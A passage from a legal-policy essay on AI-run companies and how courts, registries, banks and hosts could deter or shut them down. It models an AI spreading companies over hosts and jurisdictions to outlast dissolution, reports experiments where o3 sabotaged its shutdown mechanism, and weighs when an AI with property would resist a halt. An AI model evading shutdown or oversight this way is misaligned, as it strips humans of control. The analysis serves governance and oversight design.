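Imprisonment partly solves this problem for human-run companies, because a manager can go to prison even if the company is broke. An M-corp has nobody to imprison, so deterrence depends much more on how much money the authorities can reach. The threat of dissolution might also deter an M-corp that cared about its future income, but not if it could continue the business through a sister company the next day.

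Proving a crime might also be difficult. Markovic explains that a corporation's guilt usually depends on what its employees intended. An M-corp's intentions would be in its reasoning logs, which could run to millions or billions of documents, and some developers are training models to reason in forms that are harder for people to read. But readable logs could give prosecutors more evidence than they usually have about a human manager's thinking, and many civil penalties don't require proof of intent.

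### Following the assets

Three established doctrines can make one company, or the people behind it, pay for what another company did. All three could make M-corps easier to deter, but none directly stops their software.

**Veil piercing** lets a court ignore the separation between a company and its owners. Dallas Justice's *When Businesses are Charged with Crimes* explains that the people who ran the business and committed the wrongdoing can then become personally liable. An M-corp has no such people, so a creditor would have to use veil piercing against a parent or sister company instead.

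In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. A pedestrian injured by one of the cabs tried to make the owner pay. New York's highest court held that dividing the fleet was not enough to make him personally liable, but said the larger business could be liable if the companies were really parts of it. Other courts are less receptive to this second argument. In 2008, the Texas Supreme Court refused to make one company pay another's debts merely because they operated as a single enterprise.

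Courts would have strong grounds to treat M-corps as one business if the companies ran the same software, shared customers and moved money around freely. Chatman (2021) has proposed treating companies with shared ownership or management as a "corporate family". If courts accepted that copies of one AI count as shared management, they could apply such a rule to the whole group, and copying software would largely lose the advantage LoPucki saw in it. He thought it avoided the problem a human faces, since a human who controls several companies gives courts a reason to ignore their separateness. He also notes that many European countries apply the law of the place of registration to veil piercing, so a European court might have to consult Marshall Islands law.

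**Fraudulent-transfer law**, which many American states now call voidable-transfer law, applies when a company gives away money to avoid paying a debt. Suppose an M-corp with $300,000 owes a $250,000 penalty and sends $290,000 to a sister company, receiving nothing in return. The state can recover the money it is owed from the sister company. If the sister company has passed the money to a third company, the state can usually pursue that company too. Normally, only a recipient that paid a fair price in good faith is safe.

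The state can recover the money without proving what the AI intended if the company received much less in return than it paid and could not pay its debts afterwards. Creditors usually have four years to sue. Recovery would be difficult in practice because an AI could make twenty transfers in an afternoon, and investigators would have to trace each one. If the money ended up in a foreign account or in bitcoin, a judgment against the last recipient might be impossible to collect.

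A company that buys another's assets does not normally take on its debts, but under **successor liability** courts make exceptions if the sale was really a merger, if it was fraudulent, or if the buyer is a "mere continuation" of the seller. A new company with the same website, suppliers and software as the old one would look like a continuation. But courts often also ask whether the two companies have the same owners, and it's unclear how they would apply that test to companies with no owners.

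If these doctrines together let the authorities reach the whole group, with $200,000 in each of 1,000 companies, the group would have $200 million at stake and they could collect a $600,000 fine. Breaking the rule would then have an expected cost of $120,000 and would no longer be profitable. This works only if investigators can show that the companies belong together, so it matters a great deal whether registries record who controls them.

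### Companies run by humans do this too

An obvious reply to Hoel and Aguirre, illustrated by the taxi fleet, is that human-run businesses already divide themselves into many companies, move assets between them and accept fines as an expense. *Criminal Subsidiaries* (Jennings, 2024) describes settlements in which a subsidiary pleads guilty so that its parent avoids a conviction and consequences such as losing the right to bid for government contracts. Braman, Gabaldan and Cho (2025) write in *Reconstituting Corporate Power & Accountability* that companies have come to treat fines and deferred prosecutions as "mere costs of doing business".

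Pasquale (2024) argues in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* that the main effect of corporate rights has been to weaken the rights of workers, consumers and voters. On this view, AI-run companies without human members would make an existing problem worse, and the remedy would be to limit the rights of all companies.

The reply is right about the tactics. LoPucki's own evidence also weakens his claim that human-run companies are hard to multiply, since it shows that one person can be a director of 4,000 companies. But such a person only signs papers. Running 4,000 active businesses would take thousands of managers, any of whom might refuse an order, keep a copy of an email or testify in exchange for a lighter sentence. An AI could run all the businesses without anyone who might do these things. Prosecutors who accept a subsidiary's guilty plea can also still charge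 individuals, though they seldom do.

### What all the copies share

An AI that creates more companies by copying may still rely on the same banks, hosts and registries for all of them, so an order to one of these could affect hundreds of companies at once.

Banks have frozen accounts on this scale before. The corporate-data firm Sayari reports that Mexico's financial intelligence unit blocked 1,939 accounts allegedly linked to one criminal organisation, the CJNG. Only 167 belonged to companies or other legal entities, and most of the rest to individuals. Authorities can therefore act against many account holders together once they have linked them. Hoel and Aguirre suggest that stricter anti-money-laundering standards could cut M-corps off from banks, though companies that held bitcoin could continue for a while.

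A registry can strike off many companies, but this only ends their legal existence, and the registry may not want to lose the fees. Authorities seldom use this power in bulk. Progressive Charlestown's *Capital Punishment* (2019) reports that Delaware's attorney general went to court to dissolve 15 entities over their involvement in crime, which is few compared with thousands of M-corps.

Hosts are the most important bottleneck because they can stop the software itself. If all the companies rent the same AI model, its developer can do the same. LoPucki largely left this possibility out of his argument. He acknowledged that governments might succeed by regulating algorithms directly, but assumed in his article that they wouldn't, because an intelligent program could keep backups in several countries and encrypt itself to avoid detection. His four claims therefore support the conclusion that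 company law alone can't stop AI-run companies.

### One thousand companies

Suppose an AI runs 1,000 companies. Each month the authorities dissolve 40 and the AI forms 50. After a year the authorities have dissolved 480 companies, but the AI runs 1,120. Forming 50 companies at $70 each costs the AI $3,500 a month, probably less than the authorities spend on a single contested case.

If the authorities dissolved 60 a month instead, the group would shrink by 10 a month and take more than eight years to disappear. Starting early would help if the AI formed companies in proportion to the size of the group. If it added 5 per cent a month and the authorities dissolved 40 companies a month, a group of 800 would stay the same size. A group of 1,000 would grow to about 4,500 in five years, while a group of 700 would be gone in under four.

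These figures all count companies. The next table shows that the results are different for the software. Each row starts again from 1,000 companies, and all the numbers are invented.

| What happens | Companies that remain | Companies whose software is running |
|---|---|---|
| The authorities dissolve 40 and the AI forms 50 | 1,010 | 1,010, plus perhaps the 40 that are winding up |
| The one host they all use blocks the group | 1,000 | 0 |
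| The companies are spread evenly over ten hosts, and one host blocks them | 1,000 | 900 |
| A bank used by 600 of them freezes their accounts | 1,000 | 1,000, until the 600 run out of money |

If the companies share a hosting provider, blocking their accounts there does more to stop the AI than years of dissolutions, although the companies still exist afterwards. But the provider has to know which accounts to block. The companies may appear to it as 1,000 customers with different names and payment details, and an order that names one company would stop only that one. The provider could look for accounts that run identical software, but honest customers often run identical software too.

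The AI could also spread its companies over ten hosts in advance. This would cost more than forming companies, because each new host needs a working copy of the software and a way to be paid. If one host blocked its 100 companies, the AI could restart them on the other nine. The authorities would need all ten hosts to act at about the same time. If one host were in a country that refused to cooperate, its 100 companies could keep running, and the AI could restart the rest there.

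## The case that a company makes an AI easier to stop

Some scholars think that critics such as LoPucki make the wrong comparison. AI-run companies may be harder to control than companies run by people, yet easier to control than AI agents that do business without a company. Suppose the AI behind those 1,000 companies had never registered any of them, and ran the same businesses with bitcoin and borrowed identities. The authorities would have no companies to dissolve, no register to search and no bank accounts to freeze, and a customer who lost money would not know whom to sue.

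Bayern has long regarded these entities as useful, partly because they settle who can sue when a program's deal goes wrong.

Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and John Nay made a similar case in *Science* in 2023. In *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, they argued that giving powerful AI a legal form would be better than trying to ban it, because courts would then have a legal entity to act against. They also wanted developers to train AI systems to understand the law and to check whether other systems comply with it. Nay has a commercial interest in this because he founded Norm Ai, which sells AI agents that check compliance with regulations.

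### Finding out which AI did it

Arbel, Salib and Goldstein have developed the idea in the most detail with their A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. *How to Count AIs* begins with a fictional story set in 2030, in which a householder lets Claude improve a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another developer's model and sends out cheaper agents to test nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheaper agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

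AIs lack two kinds of identification. "Thin" identity ties an AI's acts to a human who may have to answer for them, much as banks must identify their customers. "Thick" identity distinguishes one lasting AI agent, with reasonably stable goals, from another.

Arbel, Salib and Goldstein think the law needs penalties for both AI agents and their owners. If a Walmart employee attacks someone, a court may hold Walmart liable for careless hiring or supervision, but it would be strange if nobody could punish the employee, who knew about the plan and could have dropped it. They expect AI agents to act increasingly in ways their owners could not have foreseen. Penalties would then have to fall on the right agent and affect its own prospects.

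They illustrate the second requirement with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty doesn't care about her, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, punishing only one will not deter either. The law has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

An A-corp would have the same legal powers as any other company, and its owners would normally have the same protection from its debts. Its founders would have to disclose its human owners, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was on the public record.

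The other novelty is a digital signature. The human owner would give an AI manager a secret key, and only acts signed with that key, or with a more limited key the manager had issued, would legally bind the company. One subordinate agent might have permission to inspect network settings, and another to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check each signature against a public registry in a fraction of a second. The company could not escape liability by blaming a subordinate agent, because the company would be the only actor in law.

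Voluntary registration would not be enough, since an AI agent trying to hide would not register and some of its customers might prefer not to ask whether it had. Arbel, Salib and Goldstein would eventually require AI agents that take significant actions to operate through A-corps. Businesses would have to check the agents' credentials, and those that failed to do so might share the liability. A milder version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and health care.

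### How registration could help with a shutdown

If these rules applied to hosts, they would solve part of the problem with the 1,000 companies. A host that now sees 1,000 unrelated customers would know which registered company held each account, and investigators could look up the owners. An order could then cover every account whose companies share an owner. This would fail if the AI had found 1,000 different people to act as owners, but recruiting them would be slower and riskier than filling in forms.

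Registration could also make it harder to restart a halted AI. A copy of an AI's weights does nothing until somebody runs it, and *How to Count AIs* compares weights in a folder to "DNA in a test tube". A host that ran an unregistered copy would have a customer it could not sue. If the law also penalised hosts for running such copies, most would probably refuse. An AI that had its own machines, or found one host willing to break the rule, could still restart.

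Arbel, Salib and Goldstein argue that even if such companies register in the most permissive country, governments can impose the requirements wherever an AI needs access, for example to American customers or to computing. This is a better approach than hoping every registry in the world will tighten its rules, though it depends on cooperation from the countries where the computers are.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has objected that legal personhood would give AI a master key to the financial, economic and political systems. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, answers that AI agents are entering those systems anyway. It argues that registration, credentials that the state can revoke, and disclosure of owners would make personhood a way to restrain them.

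Once its credentials were revoked, the agent could no longer sign a contract or move the company's money through a bank that followed the rules, but it would keep running until the host cut it off or the prepaid computing ran out. Even so, an official with an A-corp's registration number would be much better placed to stop it than the attorney general who has only a false invoice and does not know which host to call.

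### From a shared budget to shared goals

A register can identify a company's human owners, but it cannot show whether the AIs inside the company are acting together. Arbel, Salib and Goldstein expect that problem to solve itself, for these reasons:

1. An AI agent pursues goals, in the sense that it acts to bring about some result and tries another route when one fails. It need not be conscious.
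2. Whatever the goal, the agent needs resources, above all computing. They call this the "resource constraint thesis".
3. The A-corp owns the resources, and the AI that holds the main key controls them.
4. If the keyholder gives wide powers to an AI with different goals, it may lose the resources and has no legal remedy. It will therefore share wide powers only with AIs that it has good reason to think share its goals, and give the rest narrow permissions.
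5. Some keyholders will misjudge this. Their companies will waste money on conflicting projects and fail, so the companies that survive will mostly be those with a consistent set of goals.
6. Fines and damages reduce a company's resources, so the AIs in charge will take care to avoid them.

Suppose one copy of Claude is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. If the first copy holds the key, it might let the second research taxi fares but not buy tickets, and it could widen those permissions later if the second proved reliable. The second might accept this arrangement because it can do very little without the company's money.

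The first three steps are fairly safe assumptions, but the fourth requires an AI to know its own goals and to judge those of others. An exact copy's goals should be the easiest to judge. But the original may want to be the one that helps the user, rather than just want the user to get help, and that would make even an exact copy a competitor. Arbel, Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs may misjudge these goals, so their argument needs the fifth step.

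A company's survival is weaker evidence of common goals than it seems. Companies fail when they run out of money, and plenty of human businesses have made money for years while their managers fought each other. Not everyone inside a surviving A-corp would share its goals, either. A keyholder might let less trusted agents use some of the company's computing for their own purposes in return for their work, much as a shop pays a stock clerk who has no interest in retail. The group in control may well have common goals, but the other agents wouldn't adopt those goals just because they share a budget.

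The sixth step has a similar weakness. An A-corp that responds to liability would still break a rule whenever the expected fine was smaller than the profit, as an M-corp would. Good internal organisation might only make the A-corp better at noticing these opportunities.

If copies of one AI ran two A-corps and treated a success for either as a success for both, they would be a single agent, and fining one company would do little to deter it. Arbel, Salib and Goldstein expect the cost of registering and funding each company to discourage this arrangement, and observe that AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries. But LoPucki found that registration alone can be very cheap, so most of the cost would have to come from a minimum capital requirement.

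The whole argument is a prediction, since no A-corps exist. Arbel, Salib and Goldstein have built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models react to changes in legal penalties. The simulation bears on the easier claim, that an AI responds to incentives, but not on whether several AIs that share a bank account come to pursue the same goals.

Thin identity matters more than thick identity for a shutdown. Someone who wants to halt an AI has to find the machines and a person who can switch them off, but doesn't need to know how many agents are involved or what they are trying to achieve. Thick identity becomes important if the AI might resist.

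### What an AI with property stands to lose

*How to Count AIs* cites 2025 experiments in which Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would let themselves be shut down. In the initial runs, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100. Models that already resisted did so more often when the researchers told them that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again.

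Arbel, Salib and Goldstein hope that AIs in an A-corp would come to treat the company's survival as their own. Halting one copy would then matter little, because the company would still have its property and contracts. They concede that a copy might also resist to protect itself.

Their proposal would help a host that wanted to turn off one machine. But they count the end of the A-corp as the "genuine shutdown", even if the weights still exist somewhere. An AI that had learned to think this way might give up a server without protest and then spend all the company's money contesting its dissolution, even though dissolution would not itself halt any copy of the AI. It would also have good reason to resist an order to halt every copy, since the company would then exist only on paper.

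Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue more generally, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, that AIs with legal rights would have more reason to cooperate. They would give capable AIs themselves the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, with or without a company. They start from a game in which humans and an AI with different goals each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. The payoffs measure how well each side does by its own standards.

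| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

Humans and the AI would both be better off with peace than with war, but each does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. If humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. If they don't, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. The same is true for humans, so both attack. Threatening the AI with punishment adds little deterrence, because it already expects the humans who own it to switch it off or retrain it.

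A right not to be deleted would not reliably change this, because it only moves value from one side to the other. Salib and Goldstein show that it could work with the numbers above. Humans would make the AI work for them but treat it well enough that it got 1,500, more than it could get by fighting, and they would keep 3,500. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to stop the AI from fighting. That would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone, so the bargain would collapse.

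Trade creates value for both sides. Humans might supply computing power and the AI a cancer treatment, and after enough such exchanges both would expect more from continuing to trade than from a single successful attack. Property matters because a contract is worthless to a party that cannot keep what it earns. Property also gives courts something to take away. Even then, Salib and Goldstein find that mutual attack remains a stable outcome alongside peace, so each side still has to believe that the other will cooperate.

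In their model, a human "attack" includes switching the AI off, so in the peaceful outcome humans leave it on. The model therefore gives an AI a reason not to attack people who keep trading with it, but it doesn't follow that the AI would accept being shut down by people who had decided to stop trading.

One objection is that an AI with property has more to lose from being halted. Whether this makes it more likely to resist depends on what happens to the property afterwards. Suppose an AI runs a company worth $600,000 and acts to keep as much of that value as it can. A court orders a halt. If the AI resists, it has a 50 per cent chance of keeping everything and otherwise loses everything, so resistance is worth $300,000 on average.

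| The order | Value kept by complying | Average value kept by resisting |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent halt | $0 | $300,000 |
| A temporary halt that costs the company $60,000 in lost business | $540,000 | $300,000 |
| The same temporary halt, but resistance works 95 per cent of the time | $540,000 | $570,000 |

The objection is right about a permanent halt, because the AI gains by resisting, and it gains more the larger the company is. But the property gives the AI a reason to comply with a temporary halt, as long as the AI expects to get it back and resistance is likely enough to fail. In this example, complying is better whenever the share of value lost in the halt is smaller than the chance that resistance fails.

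This fits Alexander and colleagues' point that an AI can go offline for a while without permanent harm, so safety and AI rights may seldom conflict. Alexander and Simon would settle the remaining conflicts by weighing the AI's rights against those of humans and giving the AI due process. But a temporary halt may have to become permanent if investigators find that the AI is dangerous. An AI able to foresee this would put less trust in the promise that it will run again, and the most dangerous systems would have the most reason to doubt it.

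Salib and Goldstein do reply to a related worry, that AIs would use their wealth to overpower humans. They argue that both sides would have reason to avoid war because it destroys resources. If a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40 per cent of the original total, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than that. Trade could also stay worthwhile after AIs had become better than humans at everything, because an AI might still gain by paying people to maintain servers while it did more valuable work. Salib and Goldstein accept that these incentives would fail for an AI that could win with almost no losses or had no use for human help. They would also grant an AI rights only on the condition that it does not use its wealth to become more dangerous.

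The reply offers good reasons for a rich AI to keep the peace, but they apply only while the AI expects to go on trading, and a permanent shutdown would end that trade.

Making the rights conditional matters because courts can use an AI's property as leverage only if they can take that property away. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes instead that an AI's right to own its weights and the computing it needs should be as inalienable as a human's right to bodily integrity. It argues that AIs would stay loyal to this arrangement partly because it would protect them from one another. But a court could no longer seize the computing as a penalty, and a host that switched off the machines might be committing something closer to assault than closing an account.

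### A human-controlled company above the AI's company

Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, tries to keep the advantages of a company while leaving a human in charge. The design uses two ordinary European limited companies. An AI handles the day-to-day running of the operating company, which can own assets, make contracts and sell services. A holding company owns the operating company and acts as its director. A human controls the holding company, which bears ultimate liability and can veto decisions and shut the AI down.

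Brensing prefers Cyprus or Malta because they let one company be the director of another, and a pilot in Cyprus is in development. The operating company would keep half its net profit and spend the other half on research, legal work and political advocacy, including for the possible legal recognition of AIs. It would publish quarterly reports and keep secure logs of its important decisions.

Certain events, including a crime, a serious security breach or an unjustified departure from the company's stated purpose, would automatically suspend the AI's authority. Others, such as repeated complaints or a lack of revenue, would lead to a review. If the experiment ended, the holding company would take direct control, publish an account of what happened and distribute the remaining assets.

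This is a clear improvement on a zero-member LLC, because somebody always has the legal authority to stop the AI. But Brensing also wants to protect the AI from arbitrary treatment. Shutting it down without good reason or transparency is supposed to damage the holding company's reputation and expose it to legal action. Ruth could switch off her shop's agent because she disliked it, whereas the person behind the holding company might want to collect evidence and consult a lawyer first. That delay would usually be harmless, but it would be dangerous in an emergency.

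The design also gives more detail about who may order a shutdown than about how that person would carry it out. If the operating company held the hosting account and only the AI knew the password, the holding company would have to ask the host for help, like any other outsider with a good legal claim. To avoid this, the holding company could simply rent the computers in its own name and let the operating company use them.

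### When a company helps

A company makes a shutdown easier if it has a real human owner who has the technical means to stop the software, and if the owner or a court can reach the company's assets. An AIC, the one-member company in the Delaware draft bill, would at least have an owner on paper.

A court must be able to find the owner, and the owner must have kept the power to decide. Arbel, Salib and Goldstein recognise that an A-corp's owner might take out all the money and wind the company up if the AI were using it for its own purposes. They also think the owner of a profitable A-corp might prefer to let the AI spend some of the money as a kind of salary. A judge can order a reluctant owner to act and jail them if they refuse, which is impossible with a company that has no members.

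Ruth's shop shows what happens when one of the conditions is missing.

| Ruth's position | What she can do |
|---|---|
| She owns the company, controls the hosting account, and keeps all its money in a bank | She can halt the agent the same day and leave it no money for a restart |
| She owns the company, but only the agent can log in to the hosting account | She has to prove to the host that she speaks for its customer |
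| She owns the company and controls the hosting account, but the agent alone can spend $120,000 in bitcoin | She can halt this copy, but a copy elsewhere could pay for a new host |
| She still has the hosting password but has left the company | She can halt the agent, but the company could sue her |

In the first row, Ruth could have stopped the agent just as quickly if she had run it in her own name. The company is more useful to other people, because if Ruth refuses to act, a receiver can trace the agent's spending in accounts separate from hers. But before a court can give Ruth an order, it must learn that she is the owner, and the certificate she filed in Delaware does not have to name her as the owner.

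## Reforms that would require a human in control

Lawmakers and scholars have proposed several ways to make sure that a court can find someone like Ruth, or another human able to act in her place. At least four American states have already passed the simplest kind of law, a ban on legal personhood for AI. Other reforms would dissolve companies that have no owners, put a human in charge of every company, record who controls companies and AI agents, or pay people to capture an AI that belongs to nobody. Some of these reforms would do little more than settle who is to blame for an AI's actions, without giving anyone the means to stop it.

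### State bans on AI personhood

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) dates Idaho's ban to 2022, North Dakota's to 2023 and Utah's to 2024. Tennessee's ban became law in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025).

Idaho's statute, reproduced in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". It does not revoke the legal status of any city, corporation or "other legal or business entity" that Idaho law recognised before July 2022. Tennessee instead changed the meaning of "person" throughout its code to exclude "artificial intelligence, a computer algorithm, a software program", and hardware and machines of any kind.

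Other states have tried to pass similar bans on AI personhood. Oklahoma's House passed one 94 to 2 in March 2026, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) records no action on the bill after 21 April. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes its sponsor, Cody Maynard, as saying that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would". HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that Maynard hopes to bring back some of his AI proposals in new versions. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel is proposing a ban that would also stop people using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

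These bans have little effect on AI-run companies, because an AI doesn't have to be a person to run one. Markovic points out that an M-corp would be an ordinary company that uses software to make its decisions. In its original text, *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* (Tennessee General Assembly, 2025) defines "person" to include "a corporation, firm, company, or association" and to exclude AI. Under that definition, Ruth's former company would be a person and its agent would not, which is the arrangement Bayern designed. Where a company statute requires a manager to be a "person", a ban like Tennessee's does make it clear that software can't hold the office, but the agent in Bayern's design holds no office.

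Supporters of the bans mainly want to keep humans responsible. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that Aguirre leads, argues in *Should AIs be people too?* (2026) that if AIs were legal persons, a firm could set one up, let it take risks that the firm would not take itself, and allow it to fail when things went wrong. A ban prevents that, but the firm could do much the same with a subsidiary that follows a program's decisions, and the bans don't cover subsidiaries. Brakel also writes that every decision a corporation makes can be traced to an identifiable human director. That would not be true of a company without members, so Harari's fear of "corporations without humans", which Brakel quotes, would remain even if every state passed a ban.

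The Regulatory Review makes the opposite objection, that the bans are premature and too categorical. It argues that research on AI cognition is still producing results and that the laws close the question permanently. But a legislature can repeal a statute, so the laws don't close it permanently. The objection also concerns what an AI might deserve, and a company's powers don't depend on that.

Under the bans, an AI still cannot sue the host that deletes it. The bans would also block proposals to give AIs rights of their own, such as Salib and Goldstein's, but they don't help anyone find an AI or switch it off.

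### Ohio's ban on AI managers

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced, goes further and covers the running of companies. It would bar an AI from serving as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any legal entity, and an attempt to appoint one would have no legal effect. It would also bar an AI from owning property, and would attribute any assets associated with the AI to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. Claggett told News From The States that courts need to be able to say "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind".

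Whether the bill would stop Ruth depends largely on the words "similar role". Her company's operating agreement commits it to do what her agent decides, but she never appointed the agent to a position. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, by the legislature's lawyer, Strohacker, summarises the ban as covering "a leadership position in a business entity", and a judge might well find that software making every decision holds one. But cancelling the agent's position would leave nobody in charge of the company, while the agent would keep running and still have the passwords.

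The bill's definition of an owner might matter more. It includes anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" an AI system. If Ruth created the agent, she could still count as its owner after leaving the company. She would then have to maintain "proper oversight and control measures" over it and might be liable for the harm it caused. Few founders would leave on those terms. A founder who had already left would have a duty to control an agent that belonged to someone else. A court might solve this by interpreting the rule on assets as giving the agent back to her. It might equally decide that the company is the owner because it operates the agent, which would give the duty of oversight to an organisation with no humans in it.

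A founder could also try to avoid the bill by forming the company outside Ohio. The ban on AI managers isn't limited to Ohio companies, but the internal affairs doctrine might keep an Ohio court from applying it to companies formed elsewhere.

Most of the bill assigns liability, to owners and users for harm and to developers for defects. It also lists circumstances in which a court may make a parent company pay, for example when someone deliberately gave an AI-related subsidiary too little money to cover damages. Owners and developers would have to report incidents involving death, serious injury or major property damage, which might alert the authorities sooner. None of the bill's twelve sections gives anyone the power to halt a system.

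The bill has made little progress. It had a third committee hearing on 13 November 2025, according to the Ohio Legislature, and the technology industry group TechNet opposed it there. In April 2026, the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page still showed it in the Technology and Innovation Committee. In November 2026, *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported that lawmakers were likely to miss their December deadline for AI legislation generally. If the bill hasn't passed when the two-year session ends, it will lapse, and Claggett would have to reintroduce it in 2027.

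### Dissolution that no agreement can prevent

Bayern's zero-member LLC works only if its founder can waive the uniform act's rule that a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. A legislature could settle the dispute over whether founders can do this with a one-line amendment adding the rule to the list of provisions that an operating agreement may not change. New York, which allows the operating agreement to set how long a company can go without members, could cap that period.

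This would prevent a founder in those states from planning a company that lasts indefinitely without members. The rule would need an exception for shelf companies, which have no members because nobody has bought them yet. It could also unintentionally dissolve a family's company. If Ruth died and her daughter, living abroad, heard about the company only on day 100, it would already have dissolved. The rule could avoid this by letting an heir who was ready to become a member revoke the dissolution.

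Two companies that own each other would escape the rule, because each would have a member throughout the 90 days. Fagan writes that the law already "requires natural persons to sit at the top of chains of ownership". Such a requirement would make this arrangement unlawful, but Bayern found nothing in LLC statutes to prevent it. A stronger version of the rule would treat a company as having no members unless its chain of owners ended with a living human. A paid human owner who never intervened would still satisfy that version, and founders could also go to any state that kept the old rule.

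Dissolution would have no immediate effect on the software, and the agent could go on ordering stock. Ruth doesn't have to tell the state when she leaves her company, so it would dissolve on day 91 without its bank, its host or the attorney general necessarily knowing.

Under the rule, an attorney general who discovered the company could argue that it had no right to carry on business, without having to show that its agent had harmed anyone. This would help when experts think an agent is dangerous but it has not yet broken any law. Alexander and Simon rely on the state's power to dissolve companies with "(some) discretion, and according to law". A mandatory rule would settle in advance that having no members is a sufficient reason to use that power.

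Someone would still have to take over, but a company without members may have nobody entitled to ask for a trustee. The reform would speed up a shutdown much more if it also let a public official or a creditor ask for a receiver as soon as the 90 days ended. The receiver could then cancel the hosting account.

### A human with real control

According to Markovic, Hoel and Aguirre recommend a broader rule that no company should form or operate in a jurisdiction unless a human the authorities can identify actually controls it and answers for its actions. The rule would cover a company without members, a pair of companies that own each other, and a company whose human owner has signed away the power to intervene. Because it applies wherever a company operates, founders could not avoid it just by registering in the Marshall Islands. Hoel and Aguirre admit, though, that they haven't worked out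 how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another.

The proposed reforms also lack a way to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. The human-director rules in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom already have this weakness, as LoPucki's sample contract for a nominee director shows. Since November 2025, new directors of British companies have had to verify their identity. This makes it harder to invent a director, but a verified director may still not know what the company's software is doing.

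Limiting how many companies one person can direct would help a little. India's Companies Act 2013 generally sets the limit at 20. With a similar limit, the AI with 1,000 companies would need at least 50 people as directors, any of whom might talk to the police.

Making nominees personally liable for a company's fines would raise what they charge for the use of their names. Suppose a nominee charges $200 a month, or $2,400 a year. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year of a $500,000 fine, the expected cost to the nominee is $10,000 a year, and the job is no longer worth taking at that fee. A nominee who owns nothing has less to fear from a fine, and the same problem arises with a company that owns nothing.

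The nominee could go to prison, but courts are usually reluctant to jail people for things they knew nothing about. The threat of prison might not deter the AI either. It would deter people from working for the AI, but that would matter only if the AI couldn't find a replacement.

The rule therefore depends on what "real control" means. To shut down the agent, the human would need authority to stop it without its agreement and access to the accounts it runs on. The agent must also be unable to dismiss the human first. Regulators could test this by asking the named person to suspend the agent for an hour. A nominee who needed to get the password from the agent would fail. The test would not detect copies running on other accounts, but it would be better evidence of control than a name on a form.

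Requiring a human in control could speed up a shutdown more than any other reform that deals with companies. A court would know whom to order to shut the company down, and that person could comply the same day. But if regulators never checked that the person actually had control, the rule would only identify someone to hold responsible.

### Rhee's case for AI managers in private firms

Robert Rhee, a law professor at the University of Florida, would let an AI manage a business as a legal person in its own right, but only if the business is private and noncorporate, such as an LLC or a partnership (*Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, 2024). Corporations would keep human directors and officers.

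Rhee's proposal concerns a future AI with self-awareness, agency and what he calls "unique intelligence", the ability to handle complex tasks without exact instructions and to learn from experience. Whether it served as a tool or replaced human workers, such an AI would be property inside the firm. Rhee thinks it could create more value as a manager, standing outside the firm as a human manager does. He argues that the law already requires corporate managers to be natural persons but lets other legal persons manage noncorporate firms. He would keep that distinction because corporations have been more consequential and can do more harm to the rest of society.

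In LoPucki's experiment with BA 230 Corporation, Delaware accepted a filing for a corporation with no board and an LLC as its manager. This suggests that the existing line between corporations and LLCs is less firm than Rhee believes. The line also fits the risk poorly, because an LLC can be as large as a corporation and Bayern's method uses an LLC. If the aim is to ensure that a human can stop the AI, it would make more sense to base the rule on who can remove the manager than on the type of company.

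Rhee does attach conditions, including federal registration and reporting, capital requirements and rules for removing AI managers. The removal rules are the most relevant to a shutdown, and they work well if the firm has human owners who can use them, but in a company without members there might be nobody entitled to remove the AI. Removing the AI as manager would not switch it off, although the new manager could then do so. The four states that have banned AI personhood would also have to change their laws, because Rhee's proposal makes the AI manager a legal person.

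### Registers of owners and of AI agents

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was the main American attempt to record the humans behind companies. It required most small companies to send the Treasury the name, date of birth, address and identity-document number of each "beneficial owner", meaning any human who owned or controlled at least 25 per cent of the company or had "substantial control" over it. The act exempted many regulated businesses, as well as companies with a US office, more than 20 full-time US employees and more than $5 million in annual US sales. An AI-run business with hardly any staff would have had to report.

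Ruth's former company would have had nobody to name, because no human owns any of it and the agent that controls it is not human. The Treasury bureau that ran the register told companies it expected each to have at least one human with substantial control. The company could have left the space blank, which would have prompted questions, or given a false name, which was a crime if done wilfully.

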